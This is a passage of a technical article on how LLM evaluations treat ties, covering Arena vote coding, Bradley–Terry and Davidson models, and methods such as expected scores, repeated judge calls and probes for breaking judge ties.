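MT-Bench has win rates both with and without ties, and Arena-Hard gives ties half credit. Researchers don't always report Arena-Hard results that way. Pang and colleagues give two figures for their DPO-trained model, 20.4% and 31.2%. If the lower figure gave ties no credit and the higher one gave them half, about 22% of the comparisons were ties.

AlpacaEval mostly avoids exact ties by using graded preferences. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the judge outputs a single token to pick the better answer, and the framework uses the probabilities of both possible tokens instead of only the likelier token. A model's win rate is the average probability that the judge assigns to it over a fixed baseline. If the judge favours a model with a probability of 0.55 on every prompt, the win rate is 55%, whereas counting only the preferred answer would give 100%. A graded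 win rate therefore combines how often the judge prefers the model with how confident it is, and a near-tie counts as about half a win.

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and chooses the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". According to LMArena, the company that runs the site, the Arena-Rank software package calculates all its leaderboards with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise results into one score per model. An extension adjusts for style. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the calculation reweights votes because some models appear more often than others.

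Neither page explains how a tie enters the calculation. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, report that Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, similarly describe the 2023 leaderboard as counting each draw as a simultaneous win and loss.

### When both answers are bad

A "both are bad" vote differs from an ordinary tie because the voter also rejects both answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of Arena's voting data, codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss as 0. It codes a "both are bad" vote as 0 for both models, the same as a loss.

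This choice affects comparisons over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes between models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ordinary ties stayed the same. In 14 pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher, which suggests that people's standards rose as better models appeared.

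Suppose a model wins 60% of decided votes and 18% of all votes are ordinary ties. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3%, the model's average under the Stanford coding falls from 48.9% to 44.2%, although neither model has changed. Giving half credit for every undecided vote reduces the drop to less than a point, from 56.7% to 55.9%, and excluding undecided votes keeps the average at 60%. In the 2024 votes, the stronger model's share of decided votes showed no trend.

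### The Bradley–Terry model

A win rate against one baseline depends on the choice of baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against each of the 20 in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. The Bradley–Terry model instead combines comparisons among many models. It gives model i a score s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))).

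The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed results most probable. Leaderboards often multiply these scores by about 174 to match the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

If each of three models has a single score, the win rates for two pairs determine the win rate for the third. In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The first two models should have equal scores, so GPT-4 Turbo should also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

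Despite such errors, comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model gave a ranking closer to the one from Arena's human votes than comparing each model with AlpacaEval's fixed baseline did. With a correction for answer length, the rank correlation was 96.4%, compared with 95.0% for the fixed baseline.

The Bradley–Terry model has no tie outcome, so an evaluator must either leave ties out or count each as half a win for both models. Counting them as half wins shrinks the gaps between scores. For example, a model that wins 64% of its decided comparisons against another leads by 100 Elo points if ties are left out. If a third of all their comparisons are ties, counting them as half wins lowers its win rate to 59% and its lead to about 65 points. If all pairs tie at similar rates, every gap shrinks by about a third and the ranking stays the same.

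### Adding ties to the model

Two older statistical models give ties their own probability. One is the Rao–Kupper model, which some of the DPO variants described earlier use. On a leaderboard, its margin d is the difference between the scores of the two models being compared, s_i − s_j, and the threshold α again determines how common ties are.

The other is Davidson's model from 1970. It uses a parameter ν, which is larger when ties are more common:

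P(i wins) = e^(d/2) / Z

P(j wins) = e^(−d/2) / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z,

where Z = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν. Without ties, ν is zero and this becomes the Bradley–Terry model. With ties, the odds among the decided comparisons still follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose two equally strong models tie 35% of the time. Then ν/(2 + ν) = 0.35, so ν is about 1.08. At a gap of 200 points, d is about 1.15 and the two exponentials add up to 2.34, so they tie with probability 1.08/(2.34 + 1.08), or about 32%. The table compares the two models at the same odds among decided comparisons.

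| Gap in points | Stronger model's share of decided comparisons | Ties, Davidson | Ties, Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| 100 | 64% | 34% | 34% |
| 200 | 76% | 32% | 30% |
| 400 | 91% | 24% | 18% |

Both models predict that ties become less common as the gap grows, but the change is small until one model is much stronger.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls half credit for ties a common heuristic and considers a model with explicit ties, such as Davidson's, more natural. Davidson's model predicts ties, which half credit can't do. But the two methods give exactly the same ranking if all pairs share one tie parameter ν and every pair meets equally often, because both then rank models by wins minus losses.

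In Davidson's model, how ties count depends partly on how ν is allowed to vary. With one shared ν, models X and Y both score 54 points above the baseline, so they rank equally, as they do with half credit. With a separate ν for each, X scores 70 points above the baseline and Y 44, because each score then depends only on the decided comparisons.

### How well these models fit Arena's votes

Bakshi and colleagues fitted Davidson's model to 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They started with a version that gave each model its own tendency to tie, then added up to six parameters for related models, such as two versions of one model or two sizes from one generation. The added parameters changed both how often related models were predicted to tie and how one-sided their decided votes were predicted to be.

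The additions reduced the average prediction error on unseen votes by only about 0.1%, and the tie parameters accounted for nearly all of that. The ranking hardly changed, with no model moving by more than 8 points or three places.

Bakshi and colleagues also tested a more flexible statistical model that Ameli and colleagues had fitted to an earlier set of Arena votes in 2025. It has several extra parameters for each ranked model and can estimate from the votes which models' results vary together. It improved predictions even less overall and made them worse for pairs of models that hadn't been compared in the training votes.

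Ties matter more when comparing closely related models. Two versions of one model tied on 44% of votes and two sizes of one model on 43%, compared with 35% for unrelated models. But when voters chose between related models, they picked the better one more often than the models' scores predicted. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decided votes against the 8B version, while the two models' results against other opponents implied 60.3%.

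Counting ties as half wins hides much of this difference. If the two Llamas tied on 43% of votes, the larger one's win rate would be only 58% under this method. Across all pairs of versions, decided votes were as one-sided as a score gap 37% larger than the leaderboard's would produce. When ties counted as half wins, this figure fell to 19%. A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should therefore compare them directly and report ties separately.

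### Ties between models on a leaderboard

Two models can also tie on the leaderboard when there are too few votes to separate their scores. Arena gives every model a unique rank but adds a "rank spread" based on confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own.

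| Model | Confidence interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1502–1510 | 1–2 |
| Q | 1496–1504 | 1–3 |
| R | 1488–1497 | 2–3 |

Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. P and R tie under that rule because both could be second, even though P's entire confidence interval lies above R's. Comparing the confidence intervals is a better way to tell whether P is better than R, and comparing the direct votes between the two models is better still.

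### What a draw says about the question

Half credit treats a tie as evidence that two models are similar. In an Elo system, a model rated 1300 should score 0.64 on average against a model rated 1200. If they tie, each scores 0.5, so with a typical step size of 32, the stronger model loses about 4.5 points and the weaker one gains the same amount. This happens even if the question was so easy that any model could answer it.

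Tang and colleagues tested whether such updates help, using votes from three Arena datasets: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that process images. Draws made up 30% to 40% of each dataset. Four rating systems processed the votes in order, predicting each result as a win, loss or draw before updating the ratings. They predicted a draw whenever the two models' chances of winning were close enough.

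The researchers then repeated the test but skipped the updates after draws, while still counting draws when they measured accuracy.

| Rating system | Average relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated after each vote | +1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | +0.7% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% |

The gains are small. For Bradley–Terry on the search data, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. But accuracy improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, and skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect. Tang and colleagues also varied how close the two sides' chances of winning had to be for a draw to be predicted. Skipping updates gave a better trade-off between predicting wins and predicting draws at every setting, so the gain didn't come from predicting wins better at the expense of draws.

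This is good evidence against updating ratings after each draw as if the models had shown equal ability. It is weaker evidence about the current Arena leaderboard, because Arena-Rank fits all the votes together, so a single draw can't make a rating less accurate for the next few predictions.

To find out when draws happen, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Compared with other questions, draws were 1.37 times as likely on those rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Most other ratings made no significant difference, though draws were less common on the most subjective questions. Easy and objective questions therefore explain only some of the draws.

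Tang and colleagues also found that the gap between two models' ratings hardly affected how often they drew. Draws were less common only for the largest tenth of gaps, by 4% to 11%. The researchers take this as further evidence that draws don't show equal ability, but Davidson's model, which assumes that closer models tie more, predicts something similar. In the earlier example, a gap of 100 points makes ties about 3% less common, and a gap of 200 points makes them about 10% less common. So similar ability could still cause some draws, but a single draw is weak evidence about the size of the gap between two models.

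How often two models tie may depend more on how similar their answers are than on their ratings. Bakshi and colleagues found that pairs of models whose answers were worded more similarly tied more often, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.43. Even very different models probably give similar answers to easy factual questions.

### Human draws and judge ties

All of these draws came from human judges. Some of the findings probably carry over to automated judges, because any judge has little basis for preferring one of two correct answers to an easy question. But automated judges also tie answers because their scores cluster near the top of the scale or their verdicts change with the order of the answers. Such ties can occur on hard questions too, and may hide large differences in quality.

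Leaving out ties could make a win rate more accurate or less. If a judge's ties are unrelated to which model is better, leaving them out removes the pull towards 50% that comes from counting each tie as half a win. But if the judge recognises a model's bad answers as losses and mostly ties its good answers with the baseline's mediocre ones, leaving out ties underrates the model. Half credit underrates it too, because answers that should have won get only half a point.

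An evaluator can adapt Tang and colleagues' test to find out which rule suits a particular judge. The evaluator fits ratings to the judge's verdicts with and without ties, then checks which ratings better predict human votes on other prompts. A new judge may tie on different questions, so the test is worth repeating when the judge changes.

Some rankings now use judges that rarely tie. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the site's AutoEvals, introduced in July 2026, ranks models using reward models based on millions of user preferences. Such judges pick a winner even between answers that most people would call equal. If the tiny score differences behind those picks are random, they pull win rates towards 50%, as half credit does, but if they consistently reflect something irrelevant, such as length, they favour one model, which half credit would not do.

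## Do finer scales, repeated scoring or the judge's probabilities break ties correctly?

A developer can try to break ties by using a longer scale, averaging several scores, or averaging the possible scores weighted by the judge's probability for each. Each method can give tied answers different scores, but this helps only if the better answer gets the higher score more than half the time, since a coin flip would order about half of the tied pairs correctly.

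Suppose a judge ties a share T of pairs, and a remedy orders a share a of those pairs correctly without changing any other verdict. Tie-aware accuracy, which counts each tie as half right, then changes by

T × (a − 0.5).

With T = 40% and a = 55%, the gain is 2 percentage points. With a = 50%, the judge chooses no better than before, even though the remedy removes every tie.

### Longer scales

Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy when they compared 1–9 and 1–99 scales on RewardBench. The table shows tie-aware accuracy when each answer gets its most likely score.

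| Judge | 1–9 scale | 1–99 scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o, short explanation first | 85.1% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no reasoning | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short explanation first | 69.6% | 73.4% |

Without reasoning, the longer scale didn't help either judge. GPT-4o tied slightly more often on it. Llama's tie rate fell from 35% to 24%, but by a rough calculation, about 5 of those 11 percentage points became correct orderings and 6 became wrong ones, which is no better than breaking the ties at random.

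When Llama wrote a short explanation before scoring, its tie rate fell from 27% to 18%. By the same calculation, correct orderings rose by about 8 percentage points and wrong ones by only 1. The explanation may give the judge a specific basis for fine distinctions.

Other evidence is mixed too. Girrbach and colleagues had five judges score 22 models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with GPT-5-mini's. Moving from a 1–5 to a 1–10 scale raised the rank correlation for two judges (from 0.36 to 0.40 and from 0.35 to 0.38), left it unchanged for two others and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.40 for the fifth.

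### Why 0–5 agreed best with people

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. The study didn't test the number of levels, so this result isn't an argument for short scales.

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. They compared the average human score for each item with the average model score using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical. The ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

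The study allowed fractional scores on all three scales, to isolate the effect of the numeric range. A judge could give 4.25 out of 5, so the 0–5 scale wasn't necessarily coarser than the 0–100 scale. Averaging six models' scores would also have broken many ties on each scale.

The ICC also penalises differences that don't matter for selection. Suppose people give four answers scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge orders the answers perfectly, but the ICC is only 0.77 because every score is one point too high. The gap between 0.853 and 0.805 could come entirely from such shifts.

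The result also varied between benchmarks, with only 25 items from each. The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement on four, including those for summaries and toxic language. The 0–100 scale was best for judging how similar two sentences are, and 0–10 was best on MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to ordinary chat. These findings don't justify preferring whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 for best-of-n selection.

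### Averaging several calls

Suppose a judge rates the blue-sky answers from 1 to 5. It gives A a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 5 with probability 0.45. It gives B a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 3 with probability 0.1.

At a temperature of 0, every call returns a 4 for both answers, so averaging any number of calls leaves them tied. At a temperature of 1, the judge samples its scores with the probabilities above. With one call per answer, A and B tie 49.5% of the time, and A scores higher the rest of the time. With five calls per answer, the averages tie 3% of the time.

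A never scores below B in this example, so averaging can't produce the wrong order, but real judges can be biased. Suppose the judge is biased toward D's rambling, and scores D one point above B in 30% of calls, one point below B in 20%, and equal to B in the rest. With enough calls, D's average will almost always be higher. Averaging K independent calls divides the variance of the score by K but doesn't reduce bias, so a coin flip would be a better tie-break for this pair.

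In Landesberg's test, averaging five scores removed most ties for the top score but raised accuracy by only 3 points. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, which an AI agent solves by typing commands into a terminal. GPT-5.5 saw a successful and a failed attempt at the same task in one prompt and scored each from 1 to 10.

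| Calls averaged | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 14.2% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 15.4% | 81.1% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 15.9% | 81.6% |

Kwok and colleagues report the shares of correct and tied pairs, and they count a pair as correct only if the successful attempt scores higher. The last two columns can therefore be calculated from those shares.

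Going from 1 call to 16 reduced ties by 5.9 points, of which 4.2 became correct orderings and 1.7 became wrong ones. That is clearly better than breaking the ties at random. But there were few ties to begin with, so tie-aware accuracy rose by little more than 1 point for 16 times as many calls.

### Averaging over criteria

Asking a judge the same question again can't reveal a flaw that the question doesn't cover, so Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash score each attempt on three criteria: whether it met all the task's requirements, whether the output had the expected format, and whether the logs were free of errors. Each criterion alone ordered 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs correctly, and the average of the three ordered 78.3%.

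This gain apparently arose because the criteria revealed different mistakes. Fewer ties can't explain it, because the scores in this test were probability-weighted averages, which never tied. Averaging over criteria can correct some of the bias in a single question, but a preference that affects every criterion, such as one for longer answers, would remain.

### Votes that include ties

A judge can also compare the same two answers repeatedly, each time voting that the first wins, loses or ties. A majority vote discards much of the information in these votes. If 12 calls produce five wins, one loss and six ties, the most common verdict is a tie, even though the first answer won five of the six decided votes.

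Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, fit a statistical model to the vote counts instead. From c₊ wins, c₋ losses and c₀ ties in n calls, they calculate

s = ½ log[(c₊ + 1)/(c₋ + 1)]

t = log[(c₀ + 1)/(n + 1)].

The first number measures how one-sided the decided votes are, and the second rises with the share of ties. They then use a version of Davidson's model:

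P(win) = e^(βs) / Z

P(loss) = e^(−βs) / Z

P(tie) = e^(η₀ + γt) / Z,

where Z makes the three probabilities add up to 1. They choose β, η₀ and γ to fit a small set of pairs with known labels, usually 50 to 100. Their decision rule minimises the expected error when a loss, a tie and a win count as −1, 0 and 1. This works out to declaring a winner only if its probability exceeds 50%, and a tie otherwise.

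With β = 2, η₀ = 0 and γ = 1, the votes in the example give a win probability of 77%, so the rule returns a win. If labelled pairs show that this judge's narrow wins are usually genuine ties, the fitted η₀ will be higher. At η₀ = 2, the same votes give a win probability of 41%, and the rule returns a tie.

Dadkhahi and colleagues tested this on two translation tasks and six tasks from RewardBench 2. The table covers four of the eight tasks and shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash's combined verdict matched the label.

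| Task | Majority, 4 calls | Majority, 12 calls | Fitted, 4 calls | Fitted, 12 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |
| Factuality | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |

On all eight tasks, the fitted model did better than a majority vote and improved with more calls. Majority voting got slightly worse with more calls on all six RewardBench 2 tasks. On Chinese–English translation, the fitted verdicts from 12 calls predicted the consensus of the other human raters better than seven of eight individual raters did.

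These gains are weak evidence of better selection, however, because the labels include ties and the accuracy measure gives credit for recognising them. If β is positive, the fitted model always favours the answer with more winning votes, and it predicts a tie when the two have equally many. A developer who picks the answer with more wins than losses will therefore choose the same answer whenever the model predicts a winner. The fit helps decide whether a lead is large enough to declare a winner, which matters for reporting a tie but not for returning one of two answers.

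The right threshold also depends on the prompt. With three slightly different wordings, Gemini's tie rate on the same translations was 12%, 21% and 38%. A threshold fitted with one wording may not suit another, and fitted thresholds didn't always carry over between tasks either.

Removing the tie option is the simplest way to get a strict verdict, but the judge may then choose by position. Dadkhahi and colleagues gave judges 336 pairs of translations that people had called equal, each in both orders. Without a tie option, Gemini picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. With one, it declared 253 ties and split the rest 220 to 199. Qwen3-Next-80B picked the second translation 363 times and the first 309 times without a tie option. With one, it declared only 32 ties and split the rest 322 to 318. Two other judges showed almost no position bias even without a tie option.

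### Expected scores

The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each:

E = Σ k × P(k).

In the example of answers A and B, both have a most likely score of 4. Their expected scores are

A: 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.45 = 4.45

B: 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.90 = 3.90.

Suppose the judge also gives C a 3 with probability 0.05, a 4 with probability 0.85 and a 5 with probability 0.10, for an expected score of 4.05. The expected scores then correctly put A first. They wrongly put C above B, but the careful readers found B better by only 0.01, and the error doesn't affect which answer the user gets.

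If the judge writes no reasoning, its average score over many calls at a temperature of 1 approaches the expected score. A single call is enough to calculate that expected score from the judge's probabilities, without sampling noise.

Wang and colleagues compared averaging over a judge's probabilities with taking its most likely verdict, using four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench. They varied whether the judge reasoned first and whether it scored each answer alone (pointwise), scored them together or only named the better one. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, though the cases aren't independent because many use the same judge or the same pairs. The gains in pointwise scoring were large. The next table shows tie-aware accuracy on RewardBench with a 1–9 scale and no reasoning.

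| Judge | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% |

In these figures, each tie between most likely scores already counts as half correct, so the gains are improvements over breaking ties at random. On the pairs where the most likely scores tied, the expected scores were right 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. With tie rates of 17% and 35%, the formula at the start of this section predicts gains of 3.7 and 6.7 points, close to the 4.0 and 7.1 in the table. The two methods were about equally accurate on the other pairs, so nearly all the gain came from breaking ties correctly.

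Expected scores don't need a long scale. Going from 9 levels to 99 left Llama's accuracy at 79.3% and lowered GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 86.7%. Longer scales help more when the final score must be a whole number. For Llama, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.5% when the expected score was rounded, and from 73.6% to 76.5% when the median of the judge's score distribution was used, but there was no gain from using the most likely score. Rounding and the median also produced far fewer ties on the longer scale.

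Wang and colleagues gained a little more accuracy by penalising uncertainty. They subtracted a measure of how far the score might fall below its average, so an answer that might be very bad lost more than a reliably mediocre one. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

Probabilities can also settle comparisons in which the verdict changes with the order of the answers. A judge may prefer answer A with 90% probability when A comes first, but prefer answer B with 55% probability when B comes first. Counting the two verdicts gives a tie, but averaging the probabilities favours A. In a test in which Llama could also declare ties, combining the two orders' probabilities before choosing a verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. GPT-4o, whose verdicts depended less on order, gained only 0.3 points.

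### A pair that tied 88 times

Kwok and colleagues illustrate expected scores with two agents' attempts to speed up a slow database query. Both produced a faster query. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and checked that the new one gave the same output. The other ran the original on a modified copy of the database, so it never properly checked its result, and its query failed the hidden test.

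Gemini 2.5 Flash scored this one pair 100 times.

| Scoring method | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Correct with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77 |

Comparing 77 with 12 greatly exaggerates the improvement, since flipping a coin for each of the 88 ties would bring the most likely scores to 56 correct on average. The expected scores still did better, with 69 correct on 5 levels and 77 on 20, though the difference between those two could easily be chance.

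The most likely scores also never favoured the wrong attempt. If a system can send ties to a person or a stronger judge, 12 correct verdicts and 88 referrals may be preferable to 23 undetected mistakes. Averaging repeated calls would also help. If each call independently has a 12% chance of favouring the right attempt and otherwise gives a tie, the average of 16 calls puts the right attempt ahead 87% of the time and never puts it behind.

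Kwok and colleagues chose this single pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often expected scores break ties correctly.

### When a benchmark counts ties as wrong

On Terminal-Bench, Gemini's most likely scores tied on 26.7% of comparisons after one call and on 5.5% after averaging 16 calls. Its expected scores never tied, and they were right 74.7% of the time after one call and 77.5% after 16. Kwok and colleagues report that one call with expected scores matched 16 calls with most likely scores.

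Much of this advantage seems to come from counting ties as wrong. If averaging the most likely scores over 16 calls was right about 74.7% of the time, breaking the remaining ties by coin flip would raise that to about 77.5%, the same as averaging the expected scores over 16 calls.

The study's test of granularity supports the same conclusion. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the number of score tokens went from 1 to 20. Here "1" presumably means keeping only the most likely of the 20 scores, since a scale with a single level would tie every pair. Kwok and colleagues also report the average score gap between successful and failed attempts, divided by its standard deviation. That ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799, which corresponds to an accuracy gain of less than 1 point if the gaps are normally distributed. Removing ties that count as wrong could explain most of the rest of the increase.

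The gap was wider on videos of robots, where the judge picked which of two robots made more progress. Qwen 3.6 35B was right on 70.8% of 500 pairs with whole-number scores, 81.5% with expected scores from one call, and 87.4% with expected scores from eight calls. We can't tell how much of the increase from 70.8% to 81.5% would have come from breaking ties at random without knowing the tie rate for whole-number scores.

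The full method combines expected scores on 20 levels, eight calls, three criteria and a tournament. It raised GPT-5.5's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 92.1% of tasks, so the method achieved 38% of the possible gain, though this is only about three more successes among 89 tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 software problems, it raised success from 76.1% to 78.2% out of a possible 84.4%, or 25% of the possible gain. Kwok and colleagues don't report results for the same procedure with most likely scores, so these results don't isolate the effect of the probabilities.

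### Yes-probabilities and probes

A developer can also ask the judge whether an answer is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score, which turns an accept-or-reject verdict into a continuous number. But this number measures the judge's confidence that the answer passes, not how good it is. A decent explanation of why the sky is blue and an excellent one may both get a probability above 0.99.

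Another option is to use the judge's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes while processing text. Girrbach and colleagues recorded these at the position where the judge would write its rating and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict quality from them. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with learned weights. Because a probe outputs a decimal, its scores rarely tie.

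They tested all these methods on ten sets of answer pairs, with random tie-breaking for whole-number scores. The table shows average accuracy.

| Judge | Whole number, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
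| Prometheus 7B | 66% | failed | failed | 73% |

Expected scores beat whole-number scores by 4 to 6 points for three judges but made Qwen3 14B much worse. Prometheus didn't follow the instructions for either probability method. When the judges ranked 22 answers to each prompt, expected scores raised the correlation with GPT-5-mini's ranking from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene. For Qwen3, the correlation fell from 0.40 to −0.15, so choosing answers by its expected scores would have been worse than choosing at random.

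Most of the probabilities of "yes" were close to 0 or 1. They still ordered pairs about as well as whole-number scores did, because even tiny differences carried some information. They matched ratings of individual answers less closely. For Phi-4, the average correlation with these ratings was 0.52 for yes-probabilities and 0.59 for both other kinds of score.

Probes helped the two judges whose probabilities failed, but not on every test. With Qwen3, a probe trained on preference pairs from Tülu 3 raised accuracy from 61% to 90% on JudgeBench but lowered it from 79% to 68% on UltraFeedback. Training data also mattered in the ranking test, which used other prompts from the Tülu collection. The Tülu-trained probes had correlations of 0.43 for Phi-4 and 0.46 for Qwen3, better than whole-number scores. Probes trained to tell strong models' answers from weak models' answers had correlations of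 0.33 and 0.37, slightly worse than whole-number scores. A probe may partly learn the style of the answers it was trained to prefer, and would then break ties in favour of that style.

### Interfaces that hide probabilities

Expected scores require access to the judge's token probabilities, which many developers of leading models don't provide. Kwok and colleagues name GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as examples. Other interfaces return only part of the distribution. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens. When Wang and colleagues used a 1–99 scale without reasoning, the visible scores accounted for only 88% to 90% of the probability on average. This problem doesn't arise on a 1–9 scale. Kwok and colleagues used 20 letters as score levels so that each level was a single token.

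They also tested a workaround for judges that hide their probabilities. GPT-5.5 wrote an analysis of the two attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and supplied score probabilities. With one call to each model, this was right on 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But those whole-number scores tied on 10.9% of pairs (see the table above), and breaking the ties with coin flips would have raised their accuracy to 80.4%. The second model therefore removed the ties but did no better than coin flips. The same was true with 16 calls, where the workaround was right on 81.2% of pairs and whole numbers with coin flips on 81.6%.

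### Verdicts settled before the score

When a judge reasons first, its reasoning often determines the score before it reaches the score token, which narrows the spread of its probabilities across scores. In tests by Wang and colleagues, expected scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases where the judge scored answers. Reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 79.3% to 72.7%, but GPT-4o's only from 88.0% to 87.4%.

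Reasoning also made the expected score a weaker tie-breaker. When GPT-4o's most likely scores for a pair tied, its expected scores were right 64% of the time with reasoning, down from 72% without it. For Llama, the figure fell from 69% to 60%.

Current judges can still benefit from reasoning, because a long analysis can find errors that a brief explanation misses. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini's expected scores were right on 74.7% of pairs without GPT-5.5's analysis and on 80.1% after Gemini had read it. A developer can average the scores from several independent lines of reasoning to recover some of the uncertainty that a single one hides.

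### First tokens that are not verdicts

Reading probabilities before the judge writes anything can also fail because the judge wasn't about to give a verdict. Suppose a prompt asks for "X" or "Y", but the model's most likely first token is "Let", the start of an explanation. A program can still compare the small probabilities of "X" and "Y" and return the likelier label.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often this happens in pairwise comparisons. Although the prompt asked for exactly one character, three Qwen3 judges failed to start with a verdict on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs in at least one of the two orders. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the share was below 3%. The failure rate also depended on the task and the labels. Qwen3-8B failed on 49% of JudgeBench pairs with the labels X and Y, on 32% with 1 and 2, and on no pairs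 in an easier benchmark.

On 924 pairs where a judge hadn't started with a verdict, its forced choice changed with the order of the answers in 829 cases (89.7%). In all but two of those, the judge picked whichever answer came first. When it could write out its reasoning, its verdict changed with the order on 47.5% of the same 924 pairs.

Accuracy differed by less than one point between the two methods in seven of ten conditions, because the judges were close to guessing on these pairs with either method. But forcing a choice with the answers shown in only one order amounts to picking the first answer listed, which favours one model if its answers always come first.

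A developer can detect this by checking whether the most likely first token is a valid verdict or score. Villuri and colleagues suggest accepting the token if it is valid and letting the judge write a full answer if it isn't. This avoided 85.5% of the generation in their tests. The check misses cases where a judge begins with one letter and then argues for the other, which some judges did on up to 5.5% of pairs. Invalid first tokens might also explain why Qwen3 14B's expected scores failed so badly, though Girrbach and colleagues didn't test this.

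### Calibration

A judge's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Among answers the judge gives a 70% chance of being better, about 70% should be better. A developer can calibrate a judge's scores by replacing each score with the average reference quality of the answers that received it. If answers scored 90 have an average reference quality of 0.80, a 90 becomes 0.80.

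Such a recalibration can't break a tie. If B and C both have score s, they get the same new value f(s), whatever the function f is. If f always increases, the order of the other answers stays the same too. If f has flat stretches, it creates new ties. This is why Landesberg's score-only calibration hardly changed recovery.

Calibrating each level before taking an expected score uses the whole distribution, so it can separate answers that the ordinary expected score leaves tied. Suppose one answer gets a 4 with certainty, and another is equally likely to get a 3 or a 5. Both have an expected score of 4. If answers scored 3, 4 and 5 have average qualities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, the calibrated expected scores are 0.70 and 0.60, and the answer with the certain 4 ranks higher. The ordinary expected score ties them because it is calculated as if the levels were equally spaced in quality.

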